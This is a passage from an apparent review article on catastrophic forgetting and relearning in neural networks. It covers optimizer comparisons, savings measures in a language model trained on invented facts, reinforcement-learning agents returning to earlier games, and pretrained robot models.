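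Recovery was also fast in absolute terms. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and reached 97.5% after five. But the network did about as well on the threes during those five passes, so most of the early recovery seems to have come from a general ability to add, which also helped with unfamiliar sums. The specific benefit of having learned the ones appeared only later. Testing the threes made it possible to distinguish this general ability from memory of the ones.

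Hetherington and Seidenberg found a similar recovery in a larger network that had learned to pronounce 2,897 English words. Twenty training trials on "pint" greatly increased the error on "tint", and two more trials on "tint" brought that error below its original level. They concluded that catastrophic interference was less of a problem than it had appeared, and that much of it came from training in strict blocks. Savings were a common measure in the following years, and according to *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1993), all the authors whose work it covers used them to measure forgetting.

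### Four optimizers on two pairs of tasks

*Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton, 2021) measured retention and relearning in the same networks. It compared four optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Plain SGD moves each weight in proportion to its current gradient. SGD with momentum also adds part of the previous changes. RMSProp divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, and Adam combines this scaling with momentum.

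The first experiment used handwritten digits from MNIST. Task 1 was to recognize ones and twos, and task 2 was to recognize threes and fours. A small network with 100 hidden units trained on task 1, task 2, task 1 again and task 2 again. Each phase ended when the network had kept its running accuracy at 90% or more for five consecutive steps. The network trained on one picture at a time, with no picture repeated, and had to choose among all four digits without any input identifying the current task. The second experiment had the same design but used pictures of clothing from Fashion MNIST. Ashley and colleagues ran each optimizer 500 times.

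Retention was the accuracy on task 1 at the end of the second phase. On the digits, RMSProp had by far the best retention. On the clothes, retention was below 0.001 for every optimizer, so it could not be used to separate them. Guessing among four labels would give 0.25, so these networks had almost completely stopped using the labels from task 1.

Relearning speed did distinguish them. The table gives the average number of steps the networks took to master task 1 in the first and third phases, and the ratio of the third-phase average to the first-phase average. Ashley and colleagues report the inverse ratio, so that higher is better.

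| Optimizer | Digits, first time | Digits, on return | Ratio | Clothes, first time | Clothes, on return | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 105.7 | 52.1 | 0.49 | 58.2 | 75.9 | 1.30 |
| RMSProp | 60.2 | 49.3 | 0.82 | 36.4 | 80.9 | 2.22 |
| SGD with momentum | 135.9 | 155.0 | 1.14 | 107.5 | 205.3 | 1.91 |
| Adam | 83.0 | 136.1 | 1.64 | 59.9 | 153.2 | 2.56 |

Plain SGD has the best ratio in both experiments, but RMSProp has the best retention on the digits. Ashley and colleagues call this disagreement perhaps the most concerning of their results, because both measures have a long history in psychology.

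However, the disagreement on the digits comes from dividing by the number of steps each optimizer took to learn them the first time. RMSProp relearned the digits in 49 steps and SGD in 52. SGD has a much lower ratio only because it originally took 106 steps to learn them, against 60 for RMSProp. Ranking the optimizers by relearning steps alone puts RMSProp first, SGD second and the other two far behind, which is the same order as ranking them by retention. A user who cares about total training would also choose RMSProp, which finished all four phases in the fewest steps in both experiments.

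On the clothes, every ratio is above 1, so an agent that restored its initial weights before each phase would have relearned task 1 faster. Loss of plasticity is an unlikely explanation, because the networks had not become slow at learning everything. With all four optimizers, they relearned task 2 in fewer steps than they had first needed (ratios from 0.37 for SGD to 0.93 for momentum). A more likely explanation is that in the third phase the networks first had to unlearn a tendency to give only task 2's labels, which a new network does not have.

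A matched control that learned task 2 first and then task 1 would test this explanation, because it would have the same habit to overcome but no memory of task 1. If that control took 150 steps to learn task 1 with SGD, the 76 steps in the table would represent savings of about half, despite a ratio above 1. The experiment did not include such a control, so its ratios combine what the network remembered with how much switching tasks slowed relearning.

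The ratio on the digits rose with momentum, from 0.87 at a setting of 0.81 to 1.14 at the usual 0.9 and 3.23 at 0.99. The step size stayed at the value that suited 0.9, so some of the difference may come from a poor match between step size and momentum. Ashley and colleagues had also chosen each optimizer's step size to minimize the total length of all four phases, which uses information about relearning that an operator would not have in advance.

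They recommend plain SGD and advise against Adam wherever forgetting is likely. The results support this for small networks on short tasks. As they acknowledge, it is not yet known whether the same ranking holds for networks with many layers.

### Overlap and interference between examples

Measuring retention or relearning requires separate tasks and a mastery criterion. Two other measures in the same experiments can be taken at any point during training, even within a single task.

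*Activation overlap* measures how much a network uses the same hidden units for two examples. For each unit, it multiplies the unit's activation on one example by its activation on the other, then averages the products. If three units have activations of 1, 0 and 2 on one example and 0, 3 and 1 on the other, the products are 0, 0 and 2, and the overlap is 0.67. The idea goes back to Robert French, who argued in 1991 that networks forget because their internal representations overlap.

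*Pairwise interference* is the change in the error on one example after a single training step on another. A positive value means the step increased the error. In the two-weight model, just after task A is learned, one step on task B with a step size of 0.1 lowers w₁ from 4 to 3.8. The loss on A rises from 0 to 0.02, so the pairwise interference is 0.02. For a whole network, Ashley and colleagues averaged both measures over many pairs of examples.

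The table ranks the optimizers from 1 (least forgetting) to 4, with an equals sign for ties.

| Measure | Pictures | SGD | Momentum | RMSProp | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Digits | 2 | 3= | 1 | 3= |
| Relearning ratio | Digits | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Activation overlap | Digits | 1= | 1= | 3 | 4 |
| Pairwise interference | Digits | 1 | 3= | 2 | 3= |
| Relearning ratio | Clothes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
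| Activation overlap | Clothes | 1= | 1= | 3= | 3= |
| Pairwise interference | Clothes | 1= | 3= | 1= | 3= |

Activation overlap predicts forgetting poorly here. RMSProp retained the digits best but had the second-highest overlap, while momentum had little overlap and forgot badly. Two examples can activate many of the same units without harm if the updates for one also suit the other. Pairwise interference directly measures how an update on one example affects another. On both image datasets, it separates SGD and RMSProp from momentum and Adam, as does the number of steps needed to relearn task 1.

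Two further experiments used Mountain Car and Acrobot, standard simulations in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley and a double pendulum has to swing upward. A fixed rule chose the actions, and the networks learned to predict how many steps remained until the goal. Each experiment had only one task and no mastery criterion, so retention and relearning could not be measured. The two remaining measures, activation overlap and pairwise interference, often disagreed. On Acrobot, momentum had the most activation overlap and the least pairwise interference. On Mountain Car, plain SGD had the most interference and Adam tied for the least, the reverse of their positions on the image data.

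Ashley and colleagues recommend reporting at least retention and relearning when training has separate tasks, and pairwise interference when it does not. Their data suggest that the raw number of relearning steps should also be reported, because a ratio alone cannot distinguish fast relearning from slow initial learning.

### Returning to the same task many times

An agent in use may return to the same task many times. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, Davidson and Mozer trained a network on pictures of four or five objects, where each task was a yes-or-no question such as whether any object was red. They introduced ten tasks one at a time. After adding each task, they trained the network on all the tasks so far until it reached 95% accuracy on every one, measured on pictures it had not trained on. The network therefore returned to the first task nine times. They repeated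 the sequence 180 times with different tasks and orders.

Relearning a task took less training than learning it the first time, with one exception. After the second task was introduced, restoring the first took more training than it had originally needed. The training needed then fell with each return, following the rough power law described earlier, and by the last few returns the first task needed almost no retraining.

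Part of the decline may come from how Davidson and Mozer counted pictures. Each pass used 45,000 pictures, half of them for the newest task and the rest divided equally among the old ones. The first task got 22,500 pictures per pass when it was the only old task, but 2,500 when there were nine. Davidson and Mozer tested accuracy only at the end of each pass. If the network always restored a task within one pass, the recorded number of pictures would fall in inverse proportion to the number of old tasks, which is itself a power law, even if the network relearned no faster. Two of their results suggest that the network did relearn faster, though the exact shape of the curve is less certain. Accuracy after a fixed 22,500 pictures of a task also rose with the number of times the network had returned to it, and other ways of dividing the pictures gave similar results.

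Because the network practiced old and new tasks together, these figures combine the training needed to relearn old tasks with the training needed to prevent further forgetting. To examine forgetting separately, Davidson and Mozer copied the network just before each new task and trained the copy on that task alone. They corrected the copy's accuracy on old tasks for guessing, then fitted a curve in which accuracy decays exponentially with further training. Accuracy decayed more slowly on tasks the network had trained on more often.

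The network had also learned more tasks by each later return, so the number of returns is not the only influence on relearning. Among tasks the network had trained on equally often, those introduced later took less training to restore. New tasks also became easier to learn from the third onward. General improvement at processing the pictures therefore explains some of the decline in the training needed for relearning, as it did for the addition network.

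The severe interference between the first two tasks depended on how similar they were. It nearly vanished when, for instance, one task concerned color and the other shape. It also vanished when the network's first layer received information about which question to answer.

Hetherington and Seidenberg observed a similar trend in 1989. They introduced new addition sums in stages while gradually phasing out the old sums. The first new set caused a small, brief rise in errors on the ones sums, and by the third new set the rise was clearly smaller. The network then went 35 passes without training on the ones sums, while training on other sums 2,730 times, and still got 91% of the ones sums right. This experiment and Davidson and Mozer's both used closely related tasks, which let a network reuse what it has learned. Unrelated tasks might not become so much quicker to relearn.

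### Separating memory of a task from general skill

A control for general skill must closely resemble the original task. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) built such a control for speech recognition. Using English, French and German, they trained networks on one language and then switched abruptly to another, to imitate children who are adopted abroad and lose their first language.

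One network was trained on German for 8,400 updates and then on French. Within 4,000 updates of French training, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word fell to 25.9%. Its accuracy was 25.4% when the researchers scrambled the information from the audio, so it was barely using the German speech. To measure accuracy on German, the researchers connected the part of the network that processes sound, which continued to change, to the original part that produces German text. Some of the drop may therefore reflect a mismatch between the two parts rather than the loss of German.

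Networks with early exposure to a language later learned it 14% faster than networks without that exposure. To test whether exposure to a related language might help too, Plantinga and colleagues compared networks that started with German and then switched to French with networks that started with English and made the same switch. English and German share many sounds, so the English-first networks should get most of the general benefit of early exposure. The German-first networks still learned German faster, so the advantage was at least partly specific to that language. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a network that had never switched languages.

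### Relearning invented facts in a language model

Zhou made the control much more specific by matching the training for each fact. The study used 576 invented facts, covering six kinds of relation, with eight possible answers per relation and twelve invented names per answer. For example, one fact is that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. Zhou discarded candidate facts if the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, already favored the chosen answer.

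For every fact, three copies of the model had different histories:

- The *learned* copy trained on the fact itself, along with a registry code for Myrorak.
- The *control* copy trained on the same registry code and on a sentence that gave zoridium as the element of another name. It saw both words equally often but never together.
- The *wrong* copy trained on the registry code and on a sentence that gave Myrorak a different element, queltrium.

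All three then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, with no reminders of the original facts. After 100 steps, Zhou trained a separate copy from each history on two sentences stating the correct fact, and tested it on questions worded differently. The main comparison used 192 facts that had not been used to choose the settings.

Zhou measured progress in log-odds, in nats. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer among the eight possible answers. The gain is the rise in log-odds since the start of relearning, averaged over tests after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. The savings are the learned copy's gain minus the control's.

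The savings were reliable but small, averaging 0.177 nats. The three runs with different random seeds gave 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in each. An extra 0.177 nats multiplies the odds by 1.19, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 54%.

Zhou also measured the advantage in training updates, counting how many each copy needed to reach a probability of 0.9. The learned copy needed about 0.69 fewer updates than the control. Learning a completely new fact took 3.7 to 4.0 updates, which gives the saving of about 18% mentioned earlier. This figure is less certain than the one in nats because the new facts were a separate set and the confidence interval for one of the three seeds included zero. Zhou also tested the copies after two and four updates but not after three, so a saving of less than one update depends on interpolation between tests.

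The wrong copy's savings relative to the control were −0.002 nats, but two effects could have cancelled out. Familiarity with the question may have helped the wrong copy, while its tendency to answer "queltrium" hindered it. The slightly negative savings are consistent with some harm from the competing answer. A cleaner test would make the question familiar without teaching any one answer.

### Partial forgetting and differences between seeds

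The learned copy had not completely forgotten the facts when relearning began. Its log-odds were 0.38 to 0.43 nats above the control's, a head start more than twice the size of the savings. Zhou subtracted each copy's starting level, but a copy that starts higher may also improve at a different rate. The savings remained positive for every seed after two statistical adjustments for the head start. Both adjustments become unreliable if few facts in the two histories had similar starting levels, so they reduce this concern without removing it.

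Measuring gains can also make memory look like a disadvantage. When Zhou started relearning before training on any of the new facts, the savings were −4.89 nats. The copy that had already learned the answers had almost no room to improve, while the control had everything to learn. Ebbinghaus's formula avoids this problem because it compares the total work needed to reach a criterion, so a perfectly remembered list has savings of 100%. A study that reports gains after a fixed amount of training should therefore also report each learner's starting performance.

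The savings stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 nats from step 50 to step 250 of the new stream, although the head start shrank and then partly recovered. Over that range, the model's apparent forgetting did not predict its savings in relearning. Three seeds are too few to rule out a slow decline.

Zhou had planned to compare the learned and control copies only once they gave nearly the same answers, which would have removed the head start. They were to count as equivalent at a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.03 or less. This distance measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical. The copies never came closer than about 0.042, except in training that damaged the model. One attempt with wrong answers and a high learning rate reduced the gap in log-odds to 0.09 nats, but only because both copies were guessing and could no longer predict ordinary text from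 the stream.

The limit of 0.03 was impossible to meet. Two copies with the same history, differing only in random seed, were at least 0.040 apart on average, so even two models that had learned exactly the same facts would have counted as different by Zhou's original standard. Researchers can avoid this mistake by first training several copies with the same history and measuring the distance between them. That distance is the smallest sensible margin, but the acceptable margin also depends on how large a difference would affect relearning.

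Zhou's results come from one model of modest size and from invented facts that take about four updates to learn. A fact the model has completely forgotten could behave differently, and so could a skill that takes millions of steps of practice. Matched histories would be harder to construct for such a skill, because an agent that practices a game also learns its controls, scenery and rules, and a comparison agent would have to learn all of these without learning the skill.

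## Reinforcement-learning agents that return to earlier tasks

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its behavior based on the rewards that follow. Most networks in the earlier experiments labeled pictures or recalled facts, and they received the same training data regardless of performance. A reinforcement-learning agent collects its own data by acting, which makes retention and relearning harder to measure.

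### Complications in testing an agent that acts

An agent that has forgotten part of a game may no longer reach the rest of it. Suppose a game has ten rooms and the agent has lost only the skill it needs to leave the first. Its score is near zero, and it cannot practice in the other nine rooms until it relearns that skill. Its relearning time therefore includes the time it takes to find the exit again by trial and error. An image classifier that had forgotten equally little would still receive examples of every kind.

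The agent may also continue to train on an old task after the experimenter switches to a new one. Many agents keep recent experience in a replay buffer and train on samples from it. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on four parking tasks for 500,000 steps each. Two of the agents, PPO and Drama, lost much of their success at perpendicular parking once training on diagonal parking began. A third, SAC, kept its success while its buffer held enough samples from the earlier tasks. A test that ends before new experience has replaced those samples gives little indication of how long the skill would last without them.

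Scores are noisy because luck affects both the game and the agent's choices. Suppose the mastery criterion is at least 90 wins in 100 games. An agent that wins 85% of its games has about a 10% chance of meeting it in any one block of 100 games, and about a 65% chance of meeting it at least once in ten blocks. The amount of training it appears to need therefore depends partly on luck. Averaging out the noise takes a lot of computation when games are long. John Carmack, a game programmer whose company Keen Technologies studies reinforcement learning, says in the company's *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) that a full game of *Pitfall!* lasts 20 minutes, or 72,000 frames.

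Many games have no natural mastery criterion, because their scores have no upper limit. The score also depends on how often the agent explores by acting at random. According to Carmack, agents that choose a random action 10% of the time score much worse than agents that do so 1% of the time. The same agent can therefore pass or fail a criterion depending on its exploration rate during the test.

A label that identifies the current task can make the test too easy. The agent could keep a separate network for each game and switch between them, so it would never forget anything. Carmack calls this cheating, and sees no essential difference between switching games and reaching a new level of the same game. He also rules out training schedules timed to the switches, such as an exploration rate that rises whenever a new game starts. A label is realistic for some uses, though. A household robot,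 for example, normally receives an instruction that names its task.

### Measures for a sequence of games

To compare games with different scoring systems, *ARROW* converts the score p on each game to

q = (p − p₀)/(p₁ − p₀),

where p₀ is the score of an agent that acts at random and p₁ is the score of an agent trained on that game alone. If these are 200 and 2,200, a score of 1,200 becomes 0.5. The average final score and the forgetting score then work as they do for classifiers.

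Forward transfer uses the whole learning curve. Let S be the agent's average converted score while it trains on a game, and let S₁ be the average for an agent that trains on that game alone for the same number of steps. Forward transfer is (S − S₁)/S₁, averaged over the games, and is positive if earlier games helped. The difference S − S₁ is the area between the two learning curves divided by the length of training.

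Forward transfer depends on how long training lasts, even when the earlier games save the same number of steps. Suppose the score jumps from 0 to 1 when the agent solves a game, which takes 400,000 steps if it trains on that game alone and 200,000 if it has trained on other games first. If training lasts 1,000,000 steps, the average scores are 0.6 and 0.8, and forward transfer is 0.33. If it lasts 2,000,000 steps, the average scores are 0.8 and 0.9, and forward transfer is 0.13.

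The same method can measure relearning without a mastery criterion. In this simple case, the area between the learning curves of the first and second visits to a game equals the number of steps saved. With real agents, the area also grows if the second visit ends at a higher score, so it does not measure relearning speed alone.

*ARROW* measures the drop in performance between the end of the first visit to a task and the start of the second. Its recovery score is the final score on the second visit divided by the final score on the first. It also counts the frames an agent needs to reach a threshold, but the count stops the first time the agent crosses that threshold anywhere in the sequence, so there is no separate count for a return visit.

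A low forgetting score can mean that the agent learned nothing. *ARROW* trained agents once on each of six Atari games and reported a forgetting score of 0.19 for TES-SAC, against 2.26 for DreamerV3. But TES-SAC's final average score was −0.01, so it played no better than at random.

### Ten Atari games in sequence

In an early test of retention in games, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues trained agents on ten Atari games in random order, returning to the same games several times (*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, 2016). The agents used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each possible action. The researchers picked the games at random from those that a DQN can play at human level or better when trained on each one separately.

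The paper introduced EWC, the method in Kemker and colleagues' comparison that penalizes changes to important weights. When the agent trains on a new task B, the loss becomes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on the old task, Fᵢ estimates how sharply the old task's loss curves along that weight, and λ sets the importance of the old task. In the two-weight model, F is zero for w₂, so the penalty gives the same solution as freezing w₁.

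Kirkpatrick and colleagues scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level, counted anything higher as 1, and added up the ten scores. Agents without EWC never learned to play more than one game at a time, and their total stayed below 1. Agents with EWC learned to play several. The two groups' scores began to diverge when the agents returned to games that EWC had protected. The EWC penalty applied only to games with at least 20 million frames of training.

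Besides using EWC, the agents kept a separate short-term memory for each game and had a small number of weights specific to each game. They recognized the current game from the screen. Giving them the true label instead improved the total score only modestly, perhaps because Atari games look so different that they are easy to recognize.

The total score is an incomplete measure of forgetting. Because of the cap, an agent that falls from three times human level to human level loses no points. The total also combines what agents retained with what they relearned on repeated visits, so it cannot show how much retraining an agent needed when it returned to a task.

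### Carmack's observation and proposed benchmark

Carmack says a good agent should be able to become competent at a game, spend millions of steps on other tasks, and very quickly regain its old performance when it returns. He reports that current agents cannot do this when they learn online, from a continuous stream of play. They return to the old game at almost random performance, then relearn it faster than they learned it the first time. Carmack considers this unacceptable. Under the cost bound, such agents pass at c = 1 but may fail at a stricter value, and Carmack does not give the step counts needed to find that value.

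Carmack's explanation is that every update changes nearly all the weights slightly. Even if the changes for a new game were random with respect to an old one, billions of them would add up to a destructive drift. Storing every observation is feasible because it would take only terabytes, but Carmack doubts that this is enough. An agent that learns from old recordings cannot try new strategies in the game, so its estimates can become consistent with each other and still be wrong.

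Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, the slides for the talk, outline a benchmark to test for this. An agent would cycle three times through eight Atari games, and its result would be its total score in the last cycle, with no separate evaluation phase. The slides suggest 400,000 frames per cycle and say the benchmark would take about as much computation as Atari 100k, which has 26 games. That comparison holds if each game gets 400,000 frames in each cycle, for a total of 9.6 million. The agent would receive no task label. The baseline would be BBF, an agent known for learning Atari games from little experience, trained from scratch.

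The last-cycle score combines retention, relearning speed, transfer between games and the level of play the agent eventually reaches. Suppose full skill at a game scores 1 per frame and random play scores 0. Three very different agents would then average 0.75 over 400,000 frames:

- One forgets everything, but learns any game in 100,000 frames.
- One also returns at random performance and relearns the game in 100,000 frames, but originally needed 300,000.
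- One retains three quarters of full skill from its earlier visits and never improves.

This is sensible if the aim is to find the most useful agent, because the operator benefits from all these abilities, but it is less suitable for measuring forgetting. Reporting the first cycle as well would distinguish the first two agents, which would average 0.75 and 0.25 there, respectively. The score at the start of each return to a game would identify the third agent. To separate memory of a game from general skill, researchers could also train a matched control agent on the other seven games for two cycles and introduce the eighth only in the third cycle.

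The timing of the switch also matters. If it comes in the middle of a game, the agent may treat it as a death with no visible cause and learn the wrong thing from it. Carmack proposes using a separate signal for an interrupted game, or switching only when a game ends.

*ARROW* includes a similar test, in which agents play through six Atari games twice, with about 740,000 frames of training per visit. DreamerV3 learns a model of each game from a buffer of its most recent experience, then trains on play simulated with that model. ARROW is the same agent, except that half of its buffer holds a random sample of everything it has experienced. TES-SAC has an equally large buffer but no model of the games. The table gives medians over five runs.

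| Agent | Drop between visits | Recovery | Forward transfer, first cycle | Forward transfer, second cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARROW | 0.08 | 2.45 | −0.34 | 0.20 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.12 | 0.73 | −0.34 | −0.55 |
| TES-SAC | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.59 | −0.36 |

DreamerV3 lost more between visits than the whole difference between random play and single-game training. It also did worse on its second visits than on its first. Its average score during training was 34% below the single-game average in the first cycle and 55% below in the second, assuming both figures use the same reference. This is the opposite of the faster relearning Carmack describes, and an agent that restored its initial weights before each visit would probably have done better. The cause could be habits from the other games or a loss of plasticity, but the experiment had no control to distinguish them.

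ARROW's high recovery may partly reflect extra practice rather than memory, because the researchers acknowledge that the first visits may have been too short to learn the games fully. The recovery ratio is also unstable when the first score is close to zero. For TES-SAC, the middle half of the runs had ratios from −2.06 to 0.40.

### Repetition and task similarity

In *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Speckmann and Eimer (2025) switched tasks based on the agent's performance. They trained the agent on crossing a small grid with walls inside it until it succeeded in 80% of tests. They then trained it on an empty grid until its success rate on the first task fell to 10% or less, and repeated the cycle many times.

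In six of the ten random seeds, the agent took longer to forget the crossing task as the cycles went on. In the other four, forgetting and relearning followed a fairly regular rhythm. The agent never began to forget faster or lost the ability to relearn.

This design fixes the amount of forgetting and measures how much other training is needed to cause it. Return visits are also easier to compare because each starts from about the same score. In Zhou's experiment with invented facts, comparison was harder because one copy of the model had a head start. The four regular runs suggest that repetition does not always make a skill more durable, even with only two tasks. In Davidson and Mozer's experiment with visual tasks, by contrast, relearning took less and less training.

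People remember more if they review material at growing intervals, so Speckmann and Eimer tested two such schedules, Leitner and SuperMemo, on 15 grid tasks. They compared these schedules with random selection and with a method that favors tasks on which the agent's predictions of reward are least accurate. The prediction-based method had the highest final average, but the results of all four overlapped considerably.

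Skill transferred unevenly between tasks, which may explain why no schedule was clearly best. Unlocking a door and fetching a key to open one are related tasks. When the agent alternated between the empty grid and one of them, its skill at the other also rose and fell, even without direct practice. Practice at unlocking helped with the key task more than practice at the key task helped with unlocking. In another pair, going to an object and going to a door, the agent retained the object task well, but practice at that task added little skill at the door task. The relearning cost R(i, n) therefore depends on which tasks came between the visits as well as on how many.

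In the master's thesis *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which appeared online in August 2026, Graham looked for a general relation between task similarity and forgetting. The agent learned to reach a goal on a network of connected points in as few steps as possible. It stored its estimates in a table rather than a neural network. It trained for 2,500 episodes on the first network and another 2,500 on an altered version, then attempted the first again. Graham ran 100 trials at each of three levels of complexity, with ten degrees of alteration.

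Forgetting varied widely, with some path lengths changing by thousands of steps, and Graham found no statistically significant effect of similarity. On the two simpler levels, the most similar tasks caused more forgetting on average than moderately similar ones, but few of the altered networks were that similar to the original.

This is weak evidence that similarity doesn't matter. Graham defined forgetting as the absolute change in path length, so an agent that found a shorter path after the second task also counted as having forgotten. The test was also noisy because the agent chose its actions partly at random. For an agent that is 20 steps from the goal and has learned the values perfectly, Graham's settings give the best action a value of about 0.14 and an action that adds two steps to the path a value of about 0.11. If two of the three available actions add two steps, the agent chooses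 the best one only 39% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Path lengths could therefore change a lot between tests even if the learned values stayed the same.

### An agent whose card game changed

Software updates provide a more realistic sequence of tasks, since each new version is a variation on the last. In *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed the agent SpireZero through two updates of the card game *Slay the Spire 2*. They trained a separate copy for each playable character, using only the agent's own games. At the highest difficulty, the agent eventually won an average of 73% of games across the five original characters.

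Each game depends on a random seed, so Wang and colleagues could test an agent on the same 2,000 games before and after an update. This removes much of the noise. They could also reverse individual changes to find out which ones caused a loss.

The first update changed 57 cards, 69 relics (items with lasting effects) and 35 monsters, and the agents lost up to 10 percentage points. For a character called the Ironclad, almost all of the loss came from one card, Forgotten Ritual. The card had always given energy for playing other cards, but now did so only if the player had removed another card from the fight in the same turn. The agent recovered its earlier performance in three to five hours, with about 3% of the experience that training from scratch had required. When it went back to the old version of the game, it played as well as an agent that had never left it.

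The 3% figure compares regaining at most 10 points with learning the entire game, so it is not a normal relearning ratio. The second update, which changed 40 cards belonging to a character called the Fool, allowed a fairer comparison. The agent's win rate fell from 55% to 21%. After 300 million further decisions, it had regained only 10 of the 34 lost points, which was no faster than it had first learned the character. But the agent was adapting to new rules rather than returning to old ones, so its slow progress does not show that it had forgotten anything.

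A separate experiment, with the card Forgotten Ritual, did restore an earlier rule. Before the first update, the agent took the card in three of every four opportunities. After the update, that rate halved within about 35 million decisions and soon reached zero. Wang and colleagues then restored the card's original rule and offered the card to the adapted agent 156 times, but the agent never took it. During further training, the agent still didn't use the card for about 200 million decisions. It needed 400 to 500 million decisions to return to about half its original rate, more than ten times as long as the rate had taken to halve.

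The agent may have been slow to return to the card even though it still knew how to play it, because an agent that never chooses a card gets no evidence that the card has improved. The recovery began when the game itself occasionally put a copy in the agent's hand. Relearning time measured this way includes the delay before the agent tries an abandoned option again, which extra exploration might shorten without any change in memory. The agent's overall win rate on the old version also hadn't fallen when it stopped using the card, so a score for the whole game can miss the loss of one part.

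The size of the learning steps mattered more than the amount of training. Wang and colleagues limited the change in the agent's behavior at each step to about a twentieth of the usual amount. When they trained a skilled Ironclad agent for another 40 million decisions with steps of the usual size, its win rate fell from 73% to between 5% and 11%, although the task had not changed. With small steps, an agent that had already made 3.5 billion decisions adapted to an update as quickly as a fresh copy of itself. An experimenter who used large steps could easily mistake such a drop in win rate for forgetting caused by a new task.

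### Robot models with broad pretraining

The agents in these experiments learned their tasks from scratch. Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train these models on large collections of images, text and robot demonstrations before adapting them to particular tasks.

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained such models on one task after another by reinforcement learning, with no protection for earlier tasks. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns an addition to it:

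W = W₀ + BA

B and A are narrow matrices that share an inner dimension r, here 32. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The main experiments used a simulated robot arm and three sets of five tasks, such as picking up a bowl from different places and putting it on a plate. The table gives success rates and forgetting in percentage points, averaged over three seeds. Forgetting here is backward transfer with the sign reversed.

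| Task set | Success before training | Success at the end | Forgetting | Success after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 56.9% | 81.2% | 0.3 | 85.8% |
| Object | 55.6% | 93.2% | 1.0 | 95.7% |
| Long-horizon | 83.0% | 89.8% | −2.4 | 90.5% |

The negative figure means performance on earlier tasks improved. Forgetting also stayed below 2 points when Hu and colleagues changed the order of the tasks, the camera position, the lighting, the robot's location, the simulator and the model. In a sequence of 30 tasks, the model again retained its skills well. EWC gave no clear benefit and reduced final success on the spatial tasks to 66.1%. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) also finds little forgetting in such models.

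Hu and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time on the spatial tasks. The column for success just after training is the final average plus four fifths of the forgetting figure, because the agent has had no time to forget the last of the five tasks.

| Version | Before training | Just after training on each task | At the end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 56.9% | 81.4% | 81.2% | 0.3 |
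| Imitating demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 92.9% | 29.9% | 78.7 |
| All weights trained, no LoRA | 56.9% | 40.0% | 7.3% | 40.9 |
| Small network | 66.8% | 22.2% | 13.1% | 11.4 |

The small network's forgetting score of 11.4 greatly understates its loss, because the score measures only what a network loses on a task after training on it. This network had some skill at later tasks from the start, and training on earlier tasks reduced its success on the later ones by an average of 63 points before it began training on them.

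The large difference between imitation and reinforcement learning probably comes from the data. Imitation raises the probability of whatever the demonstrator did, even if the model would almost never have done it. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts can only strengthen or weaken actions that the model already tries, so its behavior changes gradually. The same limit can slow recovery, as it did for SpireZero after it had stopped choosing a useful card.

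The explanation for LoRA is less certain. Hu and colleagues suggest that training all the weights changes some layers much more than others. But training all the weights also changed them about ten times more in total, by one measure, and the learning rate and most other settings were the same. Smaller steps might therefore have prevented some of the damage, as they did for SpireZero. Raising the rank of LoRA from 32 to 512 barely affected forgetting, which was 0.6 points, so a low rank does not seem essential.

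### Whether pretraining changes the older conclusions

The robot models are a clear exception to the older conclusion that an unprotected network will lose most of its skill at earlier tasks. Pretraining alone does not explain this, because the same pretrained model lost 79 points when it learned by imitation and 41 when all its weights were trainable. Comparison with the small network does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because that network was much smaller as well as being trained on only 30 demonstrations beforehand. SpireZero had no pretraining on other data and still kept its skill at the old version of its game, which suggests that small updates based on the agent's own attempts can prevent much of the forgetting by themselves.

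The robot tasks also made retention easier. Hu and colleagues chose tasks on which the model already had some success, so it was refining skills rather than learning them from scratch. Many of the tasks shared the same movements, and the instruction told the model which task to perform. Carmack's test is harder because the games are dissimilar, the agent isn't told which game it is playing, and its initial performance is close to random.

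Hu and colleagues did not measure relearning, and the model lost so little performance that there was little to relearn. To test whether pretraining reduces the training needed for relearning, researchers would need tasks the model cannot do at first and enough later training to cause a substantial loss. They could then compare the amount of training needed to restore each skill with the amount needed to learn it the first time, and with the amount needed by a pretrained control that had never learned it.

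## Tests of whether a lost skill is erased or only inaccessible

An agent that fails an old task may have lost what it learned, or it may have kept the knowledge and stopped using it. Suppose a model stores 1,000 answers, each in its own weight, and adds one shared weight to every output. Later training could reduce accuracy to zero either by raising the shared weight by 1 or by changing the 1,000 separate weights by different amounts. Lowering the shared weight again would correct every answer in the first case, but in the second the model would have to relearn each one.

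*Recoverable forgetting*, which many researchers call spurious forgetting, is a drop in performance that a different prompt or a little retraining reverses. Researchers test for it by changing the prompt, retraining the model briefly on some old examples, training a simple classifier on its internal activations, or comparing its activations before and after the later training.

### Changing the prompt

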